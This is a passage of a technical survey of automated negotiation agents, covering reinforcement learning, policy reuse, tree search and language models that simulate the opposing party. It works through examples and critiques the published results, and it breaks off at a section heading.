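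The agent first learned to imitate recorded negotiations between existing agents, which spared it much of the early trial and error, and then improved by reinforcement learning. Unusually, its reward for accepting a deal also depended on the opponent's true utility, which the simulator knew. Accepting a deal worth 0.8 to the agent and 0.9 to the opponent scored −1, while rejecting it scored 0.8. This reward teaches the agent to turn down good deals whenever the opponent would gain more from them than it would.

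Bagga and colleagues tested the agent on eight problems in two tournaments, against competition entrants from 2017 and 2018 that it had not met in training. It averaged 0.90 in the first tournament and 0.86 in the second, while the best of the other agents averaged 0.75 and 0.78. However, the published figures for the first tournament are inconsistent. The agent is reported to have reached agreement in 100% of its negotiations, so its average over all negotiations should equal its average over the successful ones, but these are given as 0.90 and 0.93. The agent's lead is large enough that it may well be real, but its exact size is doubtful.

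### One policy for problems of any shape

The agents described so far represent offers mainly by their utility. In *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Renting, Moerland and colleagues let the policy choose the contents of each offer directly. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so one built for a problem with three issues can't handle one with seven. They solved this by representing the problem as a graph.

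The graph has a node for every issue and for every value an issue can take, plus one central node that holds the time and the number of issues. A value's node records how much the agent likes that value, whether each party's last offer included it and how often each party has offered it. Connected nodes exchange information over four layers. The network then scores each value by applying the same small calculation to its node, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of issues. It outputs whether to accept and, if not, an offer with one value for each issue.

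Renting and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected, but limits how much changing its probability can improve the training objective in one update. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising an action's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further has no added benefit until the next update.

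Renting and colleagues trained the policy for two million steps on randomly generated problems with 200 to 1,000 outcomes and a deadline of 40 rounds. The opponents were three simple time-dependent agents and one that made random offers. In tests on new random problems, the policy did well against all four. When Renting and colleagues added the 2022 competition's agents to both training and testing, the policy did much worse against every opponent, including the original four. ChargingBoul, the hand-written agent that came second in that competition, earned about 0.96 against the policy, according to Shymanski.

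The policy had trained against these opponents, so its failure wasn't due to unfamiliarity. Renting and colleagues suggest that last offers and frequencies give the policy too little information to tell opponents apart. They also point out that competition agents often play a game of chicken, each waiting for the other to give way. To learn that waiting is worthwhile, the agent has to get through many uneventful rounds. If an untrained policy accepts each offer with probability one half, it will reject 39 offers in a row only once in about 550 billion negotiations.

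### Keeping several responses and choosing among them

If one policy can't handle every opponent, a designer can train a separate response to each of several known opponents and have the agent choose among them during play. Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021) took this approach in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*. After each round, a neural network classifier uses the opponent's last 20 offers, measured by their utility to the agent, to estimate how likely each known opponent is to be the current one. The agent then follows the response for the most likely opponent, and it can switch responses in the middle of a negotiation.

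To extend the library, a separate component trains a response to a new opponent and adds it if it scores at least 10% more against that opponent than the existing agent does. The library started with a response to a random opponent and grew to include responses to a late conceder and a tit-for-tat player. Sengupta and colleagues then tested the component on seven leading agents from the 2015–2017 competitions. It added no new responses, because those for simple opponents already worked nearly as well against these agents as responses trained specially for them.

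The agent trained on a single problem, about buying a camera. In tests on 18 problems, it scored 25% more than the best of the seven competition agents. Sengupta and colleagues also compared it with 47 agents from those years. It had a higher average utility than all 47, and 30 of the differences were statistically significant. The comparison may have favoured it slightly, because the other agents' averages included games against copies of themselves and its own did not. Delay did not reduce utility in these tests, so they provide little evidence about negotiations in which it does.

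Bayesian policy reuse is a more explicit way to choose a response. The agent stores each response's average utility against each known type of opponent, and it uses the results it gets to infer which type it is facing.

| Response | Against a late conceder | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Trade concessions | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The agent starts with even odds. Holding out is worth 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55, and trading concessions is worth 0.675, so the agent trades concessions. The negotiation ends with a utility of about 0.60. From its training records, the agent knows that this response gives such a result with probability 0.5 against a late conceder and 0.1 against tit for tat. Bayes' rule gives

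P(late conceder) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.83.

Holding out is now worth 0.78 and trading concessions 0.63, so the agent holds out in the next negotiation. It has never done this against the opponent, but it can predict from the stored results how well holding out will work.

A belief over a list of types can mislead the agent if the real opponent isn't on the list. Suppose trading concessions had earned only 0.30, a result with probability 0.02 against a late conceder and 0.01 against tit for tat. The belief in a late conceder would rise to 67%, just enough to make the agent hold out. But under the agent's earlier belief, this result had a probability of only 0.015, compared with 0.30 for the result of 0.60. If several results this improbable occur in a row, the opponent is probably of a type that isn't on the list.

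*A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) combines policy reuse with neural networks to deal with opponents that change their behaviour from time to time. *Detecting and Learning Against Unknown Opponents for Automated Negotiations* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach to bargaining. When the agent meets a strategy it hasn't seen before, it learns a new response that it can reuse later. Wu and colleagues report that it outperformed existing agents in tests with winning competition entrants. If learning a new response takes anywhere near the 40,000 negotiations that Bakker and colleagues needed, the method will help only against opponents that the agent meets very often or can simulate.

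A bandit method doesn't classify opponents into types, so it can't misclassify them. Kawata and Fujita, in *Meta-Strategy for Multi-Time Negotiation*, treat each negotiation strategy as a slot machine and the utility it earns as the payout. Ebrahimnezhad and Nassiri-Mofakham (2022), in *LuckyAgent2022*, used a bandit in an agent for the 2022 competition. However, a basic bandit learns about a strategy only by using it. With ten strategies, trying each once would take up a fifth of the competition's 50 negotiations against each opponent.

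### Learning from records

Simulated opponents are useful only if they resemble real ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *An effective negotiating agent framework based on deep offline reinforcement learning*, note that simulators seldom reproduce real opponents fully and that live practice is expensive, so they trained their agent on records of past negotiations, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Green and Plunkett (2022) did something similar with past transactions from eBay's Best Offer system. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that Green and Plunkett's agents came close to the best possible utility for buyers.

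Records contain outcomes only for the offers people made. Suppose the bicycle buyer learns from records in which buyers offered 75 or 85 but never 60. If the estimated value of offering 60 starts at 30, no recorded outcome lowers it. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimate, so it keeps selecting this untested value and spreading it to earlier states. Offline methods have to keep the policy close to the recorded actions or reduce the estimates for unrecorded ones.

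Live practice can correct such errors, since a few refusals of 60 would bring the estimate down. For this reason, *ANOTO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent offline first and then continues online. An agent can also start from policies it has learned for other tasks. *Transfer Learning based Agent for Automated Negotiation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) connects the network for a new task to one trained on an old task, which speeds up learning.

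### Results from 2026

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, tested learned and hand-written agents in a simulated freight market. Programs representing shippers bargained over prices with programs representing carriers, and every shipper negotiated with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then paired each shipper with at most one carrier and favoured the cheapest, so a carrier could agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival.

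Two of the nine designs used PPO, each with 300,000 training steps. One policy trained in isolated negotiations, where its reward depended only on the agreed price. The other trained with one or two rivals and earned a positive reward only if it won the job. The table shows how often each won a job as a carrier and its average margin in dollars, counting a lost job as zero.

| Market | Isolated training: jobs won | Isolated training: margin | Training with rivals: jobs won | Training with rivals: margin |
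|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 62% | 90 | 92% | 29 |
| Carriers scarce | 84% | 142 | 93% | 36 |
| Shippers scarce | 16% | 41 | 92% | 36 |

When carriers were scarce, the policy trained in isolation beat all eight other designs. When shippers were scarce, it won few jobs but earned roughly 250 dollars on each, compared with about 146 in the balanced market. It had apparently learned to hold out for high prices, and its training had not taught it that a shipper could go elsewhere.

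The policy trained with rivals nearly always won a job, but at a low price. As a shipper, it earned less than all eight other designs in two of the three markets. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. In training, the input that describes the agent's other negotiations was fixed at a neutral value. The finished agent took part in several negotiations at once, but its code kept that input at the neutral value. The researchers didn't test a corrected version, so other causes remain possible, such as the penalty for losing a job or the small number of rivals in training.

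Reinforcement learning had no clear advantage over other methods in the balanced market. Among carriers, the policy trained in isolation was statistically tied with two hand-written optimisers and a program that had learned to imitate one of them.

Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models to bargain. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters faced GPT-5.4, a seller it had not met in training. The buyer earned an average reward of 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer and −0.274 for the same small model without training. Only part of the improvement over the untrained model came from better prices. A separate measure of how much the buyer had bargained for rose by 0.37, from 0.039 to 0.408, while the reward rose by 0.68. The rest presumably came from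 avoiding penalties. The result is good evidence that the policy can transfer to a stronger opponent, but it covers only one such opponent.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes a method for training sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten issues. The buyer is a language model that doesn't change during training. The method needs no critic, because it compares each dialogue's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. If four dialogues earn 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the last is 0.4 above the average of the other three, so training makes the seller's choices in that dialogue more likely. The buyer's words don't count towards the update, but they still affect what the seller learns, since different choices would have earned high rewards with a different buyer.

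### What practice can replace

A policy takes a lot of training but is quick to use. For each offer, Bakker and colleagues' agent compares at most a few stored numbers, whereas exact Bayes-adaptive planning is impractical even for ten rounds of the demand game. The 40,000 practice negotiations make sense for a program that will bargain every day, but hardly for one sale. Designers can also combine training and planning by using a trained policy to guide a search during the negotiation.

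Practice in simulation also lets the agent experiment without risking a real deal, since a refused offer uses only computing time. But the agent can find out which opponent it is facing only in the real negotiation. Take the buyer who makes ten purchases from one seller, with a 30% chance that the seller's costs are low. If the buyer trains on whole series of ten purchases and its state includes the seller's earlier replies, it can learn to open with the trial offer of 40. It still makes that trial offer in the real negotiation, but it no longer has to calculate whether the trial is worthwhile. If the state leaves out the earlier replies, the best policy the buyer can learn is to offer 60 every time.

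The value of that learned trial depends on how closely the training population matches real sellers, which the buyer can check by recording how often real sellers accept 40. If only 5% of them have low costs, the buyer will probably see at most two acceptances from 20 different sellers, instead of the six it expected. It could then retrain in the simulator with fewer low-cost sellers.

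## Tree search against a learned opponent

An agent that uses tree search does its computing during the negotiation, whereas a trained policy is quick to use because its designer did the computing beforehand. Before each offer, the agent simulates many possible continuations against its opponent model, records its payoff from each, and then makes the offer that did best. Backward induction also looks ahead, but it has to evaluate every continuation. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known for its success in the board game Go, samples continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, so an agent can use it in negotiations too large to work through completely.

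### One simulation in four steps

Suppose the buyer of the bicycle will pay up to 100 and has two offers left. In the buyer's model, the seller has a 0.3 chance of accepting 75 and a 0.8 chance of accepting 85. The buyer has already run six simulations. Two opened with 75 and gained 25 and 0, and four opened with 85 and gained 15 each.

The seventh simulation begins with selection. The buyer picks the opening offer with the highest score,

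average gain + C · √(ln n / nᵢ),

where *n* is the number of simulations so far, nᵢ is the number that used offer *i*, and C sets how strongly the search favours offers it has seldom tried. With C = 10, the scores are:

| Opening offer | Simulations | Average gain | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 22.0 |
| 85 | 4 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 21.7 |

The buyer selects 75 because it has tried 75 less often, even though 75 has a lower average. The model then draws the seller's reply at random, and this time it is a refusal.

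The next step is expansion. After the seller refuses 75, the buyer has tried only a second offer of 75, so it adds a last offer of 85 to the tree as a new branch. In the simulation step, the buyer plays the negotiation out to the end. Only the seller's reply to 85 remains, and the buyer draws an acceptance from the model, for a gain of 15. In a longer negotiation, the buyer would also need a quick rule for making its own offers in the remaining rounds.

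The last step, backpropagation, adds the result to every branch that the simulation used. The opening offer of 75 now has three simulations and an average of 13.3. Its score falls to 21.4, while the score for an opening offer of 85 rises to 22.0, so the eighth simulation opens with 85.

After many simulations, the buyer finds that 85 is the better last offer, and the two averages approach 15.9 and 14.4, the values from backward induction. The gap between them is small compared with the variation in results from one simulation to the next, so the buyer needs about 120 simulations of each opening before the standard error of the difference falls to half the gap.

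As in training, this exploration is simulated, so a refusal uses only computing time. The real seller never hears the offer of 75 and so can't respond to it by holding out for a higher price. But a thousand simulations show only what follows from assuming an acceptance probability of 0.3, and the buyer needs to make real offers to find out whether 0.3 is right.

### Ten billion possible offers

The selection rule gives an untried offer an infinite bonus, so the search tries every offer once before it repeats any. This works when there are only two prices to choose from. But *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (Buron, Guessoum and Ductor, 2019) uses a problem with ten issues and about ten billion possible offers, and this kind of search would never finish trying each one as a first move.

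Their agent therefore uses progressive widening. It adds a new offer to a position only if

n^α ≥ number of offers already tried there,

where *n* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. With α = 0.489 and 50,000 simulations, the agent considers about 200 opening offers, which it draws at random. Buron and colleagues found that 200 offers usually included one that was good for both sides. This is plausible, since 200 random offers have an 87% chance of including at least one from the best 1%. They have only an 18% chance of including one from the best 0.1%, so the agent will usually miss the very best deals.

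The agent simulates its opponent with two learned models. A Gaussian process forecasts the opponent's next offers, and each simulation draws a different offer from the forecast. Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian method estimates what each offer is worth to the opponent. The simulated opponent accepts any offer worth more to it than its own next offer. The agent also discards any offer it could make that is worth less to the agent than the best offer it has received, because the opponent would presumably still agree to that best offer.

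Buron and colleagues designed the agent for factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid invoices to a funder at a discount and neither side has a fixed deadline. They tested it against three agents that can also negotiate without a fixed deadline, running 20 negotiations for each of two sets of preferences.

The search agent beat Random Walker, which makes random offers, with either set of preferences. These negotiations took 3.1 proposals on average, since the agent's first offer was often good enough for both sides. It also beat Tit-for-Tat, though it earned less than it had against Random Walker and needed 34.2 proposals on average. It never reached agreement with Nice Tit-for-Tat, which aims for the Nash bargaining outcome. Nice Tit-for-Tat overestimated how much it could get, the search agent did not concede enough, and neither had a reason to hurry without a deadline or discounting.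 Both sides earn nothing from an endless negotiation, though Buron and colleagues call this result a draw.

Buron, Guessoum and colleagues (2018), in *MoCaNA, un agent de négociation automatique utilisant la recherche arborescente de Monte-Carlo*, tested an earlier version of the agent and report scores of 0.703 for it and 0.378 for Random Walker. They then tested it against stronger opponents, eight finalists from the 2014 negotiation competition, with a one-hour limit. The agent took about three minutes per offer, so it could make at most 20, and its strategy did not take time into account. On average, it reached agreement in 38% of these negotiations.

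A stricter version refused any deal worth less than 0.8. It earned more than its opponent in all six pairings that produced a deal, but it reached agreement only 33% of the time. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the original version averaged 0.26 and the stricter one 0.28. Neither paper tests an agent with the same opponent models but no tree, so the results don't show how much the search contributed.

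### Generative Best Response

Buron and colleagues chose the form of their opponent model by hand. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, trained theirs in simulation. Their method, Generative Best Response (GenBR), combines tree search with three neural networks, and they tested it on the bargaining game Deal or No Deal.

In this game, two players divide five to seven items of three kinds. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. The players take turns proposing a split, for up to ten turns in total, and score nothing if they fail to agree.

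Suppose the pool has one book, two hats and three balls, and the agent values them at 4, 3 and 0 points each. The rules then allow eight sets of values for the opponent. One is 1, 0 and 3, in which case the agent could take the book and the hats for 10 points and leave the opponent 9. Another is 5, 1 and 1, and the same split would leave the opponent only 3.

The agent has to infer both these values and the opponent's strategy. GenBR splits the joint probability into two parts:

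P(values, strategy | what the agent has seen) = P(values | what the agent has seen) · P(strategy | values, what the agent has seen).

A generative network takes the agent's own values and the offers so far, and returns probabilities for the opponent's values. It is trained in a simulator where the true values are known, so every decision provides a labelled example. To estimate the opponent's strategy, the agent applies Bayes' rule to a list of known strategies.

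The order matters because the same offer can point to a different strategy depending on the opponent's values. Suppose the opponent asks for the book and all the balls, and the agent initially considers a tough strategy and a mild one equally likely. If the opponent's values are 1, 0 and 3, it is asking for all 10 of its points. A tough player might do this with probability 0.6 and a mild one with probability 0.2, so the agent's belief in the tough strategy rises from 50% to 75%. If the values are 5, 1 and 1, the opponent is asking for only 8 points. A tough player might do this with probability 0.1 and a mild one with probability 0.3, so the belief instead falls from 50% to 25%.

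Each simulation draws the opponent's values and then its strategy, and keeps both fixed until the simulation ends, as in Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning. The plan can therefore include an offer that is useful mainly for what it reveals about the opponent.

Two more networks make the search cheaper. A value network estimates the final result when a simulation reaches a new position, so the agent doesn't have to play on to the end. A policy network gives each offer *a* a prior probability p(a), and the selection rule becomes

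average value + c · p(a) · √N / (nₐ + 1),

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position and nₐ is the number that chose *a*. With c = 20 and 100 simulations, an untried offer gets a bonus of 20 if its prior is 0.10, but only 2 if its prior is 0.01. Values lie between 0 and 10, so the search may never try the second offer. The agent finally makes the offer that it simulated most often.

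This guidance matters because the search is small. According to the longer version of the paper, *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent runs 300 simulations per decision and has about 23.5 legal moves on average, so an even split would give each move only about 13 simulations.

Li and colleagues compared GenBR with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values with a neural network and does no search. Against two weak opponents, the search agents reached high scores after a few training games, while the DQN needed many more. Against a stronger opponent trained by playing itself, the DQN still scored lower than the search agents after 20,000 games. The learned model of the opponent's values was initially no better than random guessing among the legal possibilities, but with more data the agent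 did about as well as one that used the exact probabilities.

### How the opponent population grows

The belief covers a list of strategies, which Li and colleagues generate with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a procedure from earlier work that needs no records of human play. PSRO starts with a single strategy, such as making random moves. In each round, the designer's program plays the strategies against each other, gives each one a weight, uses GenBR to train a best response to the weighted mixture, and adds that response to the list.

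The result depends on the starting strategy. In the demand game, suppose the first strategy always demands 3 out of 10. The best response always demands 7. If the next mixture puts weight *w* on the first strategy and the rest on the second, demanding 7 earns 7*w* on average, demanding 3 earns 3, and demanding 5 earns 5*w*. The best response is always 3 or 7, so the list never includes a player who demands an equal split. Starting from random demands would have added that player in the first round.

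The weights determine which opponents the next strategy trains against. Negotiators' interests only partly conflict, so Li and colleagues proposed weights based on the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains. If both players demand 3, the product is 9. If one demands 3 and the other 7, it is 21. If they take turns getting 7, each averages 5 and the product is 25. The solution therefore puts half the weight on each of the two unequal splits and none on pairs of demands that fail or leave money unclaimed.

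Li and colleagues tested these weights in Colored Trails, a game in which three players trade coloured chips to move across a board. Agents trained with one version of the Nash bargaining weights came closest to Pareto optimal outcomes, and five of the six best weighting rules were versions of these weights. Because Colored Trails has few moves, the agents used ordinary reinforcement learning without search, which isolates the effect of the weights.

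### Deal or No Deal against people

Li and colleagues then recruited 346 people online to play Deal or No Deal for 10 cents a point. Of these, 217 played against other people and 129 played one game against each of five agents. The researchers had trained more than 100 population-based agents and picked four using a simulated tournament: the two most competitive, the most cooperative and the fairest. The fifth was a DQN that had learned by playing itself.

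In training, three of the four population-based agents used weights from an equilibrium rule that spreads weight over many strategies, and the cooperative agent used equal weights. None used Nash bargaining weights in training, but the cooperative and fair agents used the Nash product in search, where they scored each simulated outcome by the product of both players' points instead of by their own points.

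The table shows average points per game. The last column is the product of the two players' averages.

| Who the person played | Person's score | Opponent's score | Average of the two | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 38.1 |
| Competitive agent 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 28.1 |
| Competitive agent 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 41.4 |
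| Fair agent | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 44.2 |
| Another person | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 48.0 |

Only the fair agent achieved a joint result that Li and colleagues consider comparable to that of two people. Its average was 6.69, and its 95% confidence interval (6.34 to 7.01) overlaps with that for pairs of people (6.72 to 7.14). Most of the benefit went to the person, who scored more against this agent than against another human.

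The DQN, which used no search, earned the most points for itself, though its lead over the fair agent is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap. It averaged 6.50 points against people but only 4.85 against a copy of itself, so its higher score probably came partly from people conceding. The study supports the view that the fair agent is a good partner, but it doesn't show that search earns an agent more points against people.

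The comparison with human pairs also leaves out games that ran past the two-minute limit. Among games that finished, people reached a deal in 482 of 483 with each other and in 526 of 547 with agents. But 15% of games with agents timed out, compared with 6% of games between people. Counting timeouts as failures lowers the deal rates to about 94% between people and 82% with agents. The agents waited about ten seconds before each move, which may explain some of the difference.

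### Errors in the model and gaps in the population

Tree search can make an error in the opponent model more harmful. Suppose the buyer of the bicycle also considers offering 60. The model gives this offer an acceptance probability of 0.25, but the true probability is 0.02. The search estimates the value of opening with 60 as 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 12 = 19, more than the 15.9 for opening with 75, so the buyer offers 60. The true value of that offer is 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 12 = 12.6. More simulations would only make the buyer more confident in the estimate of 19. Because the search selects the offer with the highest estimated value, it tends to choose offers whose value the model overestimates, and a longer list of offers makes this more likely.

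Li and colleagues tested two versions of GenBR that always assumed the same values for the opponent, whatever it did. Both scored lower than a version that guessed the values at random from the legal possibilities, so an agent that can't learn the opponent's values should at least stay uncertain about them.

The list of strategies can also fail if the opponent's strategy isn't on it. During a negotiation, GenBR's planner assumes that the opponent comes from the mixture it trained against. Like any agent with a fixed list of types, it has to model a new kind of opponent as one of the types on its list.

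Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, measured this problem in poker and in two smaller versions of Deal or No Deal. They gave two learning methods a library of 60 strategies for each version of Deal or No Deal. Against opponents that no mixture of the library could reproduce, both methods did no better than an agent that assumed its opponent moved at random, however many games they had observed. This was a hard test because these opponents' tendencies were set at random for every situation. A real unfamiliar opponent would probably bargain more like some strategy in the library.

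A Bayesian belief also had trouble with opponents who chose a new library strategy before each game, because it can settle on just one of them. Estimating how often the opponent used each strategy worked much better. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that needs no library. It could learn the unfamiliar opponents, but it came close to the best response only after 100 games for every situation in which the opponent might have to act. In the smaller version of Deal or No Deal, that is 156,000 games if the learner moves first.

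### The cost of looking ahead

The number of possible move sequences multiplies with every turn. With 23.5 moves per turn, ten turns of Deal or No Deal allow about 5 × 10¹³ sequences, and 300 simulations can sample very few of them. Designers therefore restrict what the tree contains. According to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026), RUFL, a joint winner of the 2025 negotiation league, stops its tree at a fixed level to stay within its computing time. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) uses tree search only to choose which party to approach next, then finds the offer with a separate optimisation.

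De Avila-Armenta and colleagues replaced the tree with a one-step lookahead in their freight market. They judged about 1,000 simulations per decision impractical because each agent took part in hundreds of negotiations, up to nine at once. Their search agent drew 24 possible reservation prices for the opponent, tested seven candidate offers against them, and used a formula for the value of continuing after a refusal. Among the nine carrier designs, it ranked fifth by margin in the balanced market, second when carriers were scarce, and seventh when shippers were scarce.

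Search time also depends on how long each simulated reply takes. Looking up a probability in a table is almost instant. A language model can also play the opponent, as in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), but this is slower because the model has to write out every reply.

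## Language models that simulate the other party

When negotiators write to each other in ordinary language, an agent can no longer learn by counting replies. Counting works in the demand game because the opponent has only nine possible demands and repeats them. But a seller who writes "I could do 54 if you collect it today" will probably never write that exact sentence again, and the messages it answers will differ each time, so almost every count would stay at zero or one.

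A language model can use the whole conversation, including conditions such as same-day collection, which may be good evidence of what the seller wants. An agent that considers only prices and acceptances would miss these conditions. With records of a few past negotiations in its prompt, the model can write the reply that the seller would probably give to a new message.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang, Feng and Mehta (2026) use language models that imitate the other party to choose an agent's messages. They never retrain the models. The agent adapts only because the record in its prompt grows and because it simulates possible conversations before it writes.

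### From counting to imitation

The method builds on fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 for repeated games. In each round, the agent counts how often the opponent has taken each action and chooses its best response to those frequencies. If the opponent in the demand game has demanded 4 in nine rounds out of ten and 5 in the other, the agent expects a 4 with probability 0.9. It then demands 6, which is worth 5.4 crowns on average, instead of a safe 5. A smoothed version adds random noise to the expected payoffs, which makes the agent harder to exploit and limits its regret even against an opponent that changes.

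Liu and colleagues replace the frequencies with a second language model. Its prompt contains the rules of the game and the earlier negotiations, and instructs it to play the opponent. Before each reply, the model must summarise the opponent's habits. Like a frequency count, this summary covers the whole history, so if the opponent has recently become tougher, the model may still play it too softly.

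There are far too many possible messages for the agent to compute an exact best response either, so it compares only five. It reviews the earlier negotiations, lists five strategies, such as tit for tat or a fair split, and drafts a message for each. It then simulates the rest of the negotiation after each draft. Its own model writes the agent's later messages and the imitation writes the opponent's, until they reach a deal, one side rejects an offer or the turns run out. The agent sends the draft with the highest simulated reward and repeats the procedure after the real opponent replies.

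Suppose a buyer can pay up to 63. Four of the simulations end with purchases at 54, 53, 51 and 50, and the fifth ends without a deal. The rewards are 9, 10, 12, 13 and 0, so the buyer sends the message that led to a price of 50.

Listing strategies first gives the agent a wider choice of drafts. Liu and colleagues found that these drafts varied more in wording and price than five messages drawn independently.

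With Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing four drafts took about 11 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as answering directly, and comparing ten took 29 times as many. Ten drafts earned about the same as four. The simulations can run in parallel, so the delay grows less than the number of tokens.

### Errors in the imitation

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far a poor imitation can distort the simulated rewards. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the imitation's error at one of the opponent's turns. The error is the total variation distance, which is the most by which the imitation and the real opponent can differ in the probability they give to any set of replies. For any policy the agent might follow, the simulated value then differs from the true value by at most

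ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ,

where the sum runs over the opponent's remaining turns. The errors add up, but they don't multiply.

The theorem also states that an agent with the best policy against the imitation loses at most this sum against the real opponent. That limit is too low by a factor of two. Suppose an agent can word an offer in two ways and receives a reward of 1 if the opponent accepts. The real opponent accepts the first wording with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, while the imitation accepts them with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51. The imitation's error is 0.11 for each wording, but the agent picks the second and loses 0.2 in expected reward. The loss can be up to twice the error because the agent may overrate the wording it picks and underrate the better one.

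Even the corrected limit is rarely informative. In a negotiation of ten turns, the opponent takes five. If the imitation's error is 0.1 at each of those five, the limit allows a loss of 1, which is everything at stake. The error over exact sentences would usually be much larger than 0.1, because two people rarely choose the same words even when they would accept the same price. The theorem gives a reason to expect better imitations to help, but it does not provide a practical estimate of the loss.

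The prompt also introduces a deliberate error by telling the imitation to "be optimistic and assume the best outcome" for the agent when it is unsure how the opponent would reply. As with the optimistic buyer in the two-seller problem, this leads the agent to try offers that a more cautious imitation would refuse. Liu and colleagues report no test without this instruction, so its contribution is unknown.

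### Gains over simpler methods

In the main test, the seller's cost is 43 and the buyer's budget is 63, so the two have 20 to divide. Each knows only its own figure. The same two agents negotiate repeatedly, with at most ten turns per negotiation, and Liu and colleagues average the results over ten runs. In a second game, the agents exchange two resources. Each starts with 25 units of a resource it values at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of one it values at 2.5. If each gives the other all 25 units of the resource it values less, each gains 50.

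Liu and colleagues found that giving an agent a record of earlier negotiations was not enough to make it improve. They had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times in each of 49 pairings of seven bargaining styles, such as cunning, desperate and fair. In most pairings, the agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. No style was best against all the others, so a designer could not simply choose one good style in advance.

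The next table shows how much three other models gained over answering directly when they negotiated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compares the full method with whichever of four simpler methods did best:

- *Thinking* lets the model reason for longer before it answers.
- *Rating* has a language model pick the best draft without simulating anything.
- *One answer* has the agent imagine all the conversations within a single response.
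- *Independent drafts* uses the imitation but does not list strategies first.

| Model | Role | Full method | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Buyer | +3.0 ± 1.5 | +2.0 ± 1.4 (thinking) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Seller | +2.8 ± 2.1 | +2.8 ± 1.7 (independent drafts) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Exchange, starting first | +30.7 ± 6.3 | +28.0 ± 6.0 (independent drafts) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Exchange, starting second | +1.9 ± 0.7 | +1.6 ± 0.4 (rating) |
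| Qwen3 | Buyer | +10.0 ± 2.0 | +4.1 ± 1.6 (rating) |
| Qwen3 | Seller | +18.5 ± 2.5 | +18.1 ± 2.0 (rating) |
| Qwen3 | Exchange, starting first | +9.0 ± 6.2 | +2.0 ± 7.6 (independent drafts) |
| Qwen3 | Exchange, starting second | +29.7 ± 0.3 | +26.1 ± 1.2 (independent drafts) |
| Llama 3.3 | Buyer | +4.8 ± 1.7 | +0.3 ± 2.5 (one answer) |
| Llama 3.3 | Seller | +14.7 ± 3.1 | +10.6 ± 2.4 (rating) |
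| Llama 3.3 | Exchange, starting first | +13.3 ± 4.8 | +6.0 ± 4.6 (independent drafts) |
| Llama 3.3 | Exchange, starting second | +6.1 ± 5.8 | +10.3 ± 5.0 (one answer) |

The full method had the highest average in 11 of the 12 cases, though by only 0.02 for Claude as the seller. The exception was Llama starting second in the exchange game, where *one answer* did better. The error margins of the full method and the best simpler method overlap in nine cases, including all four for Claude. The other three, where the full method clearly won, are Qwen3 as the buyer, Qwen3 starting second in the exchange game and Llama as the buyer.

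Liu and colleagues don't give the unit of these gains. They seem more likely to be percentages of the 20 points at stake than points, which would mean that Qwen3 earned about 3.7 points more per negotiation as the seller. If they were points, Qwen3 would have gone from earning almost none of the 20 to almost all of them.

Having good strategies to compare mattered as much as using a simulated opponent to compare them. As the seller, Llama gained 14.7 with the full method but lost 1.3 with independent drafts, even though both versions simulated the opponent.

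Gemini 2.5 Flash also used the method against the other three models and gained between 4.1 and 6.9. The method had the highest average in all six cases, but its error margin always overlapped with a simpler method's. It still worked when Liu and colleagues drew a new cost or budget for the opponent before every negotiation, so the agent had not just memorised a price. All the opponents were language models, and people may be harder to imitate.

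### Statements as evidence

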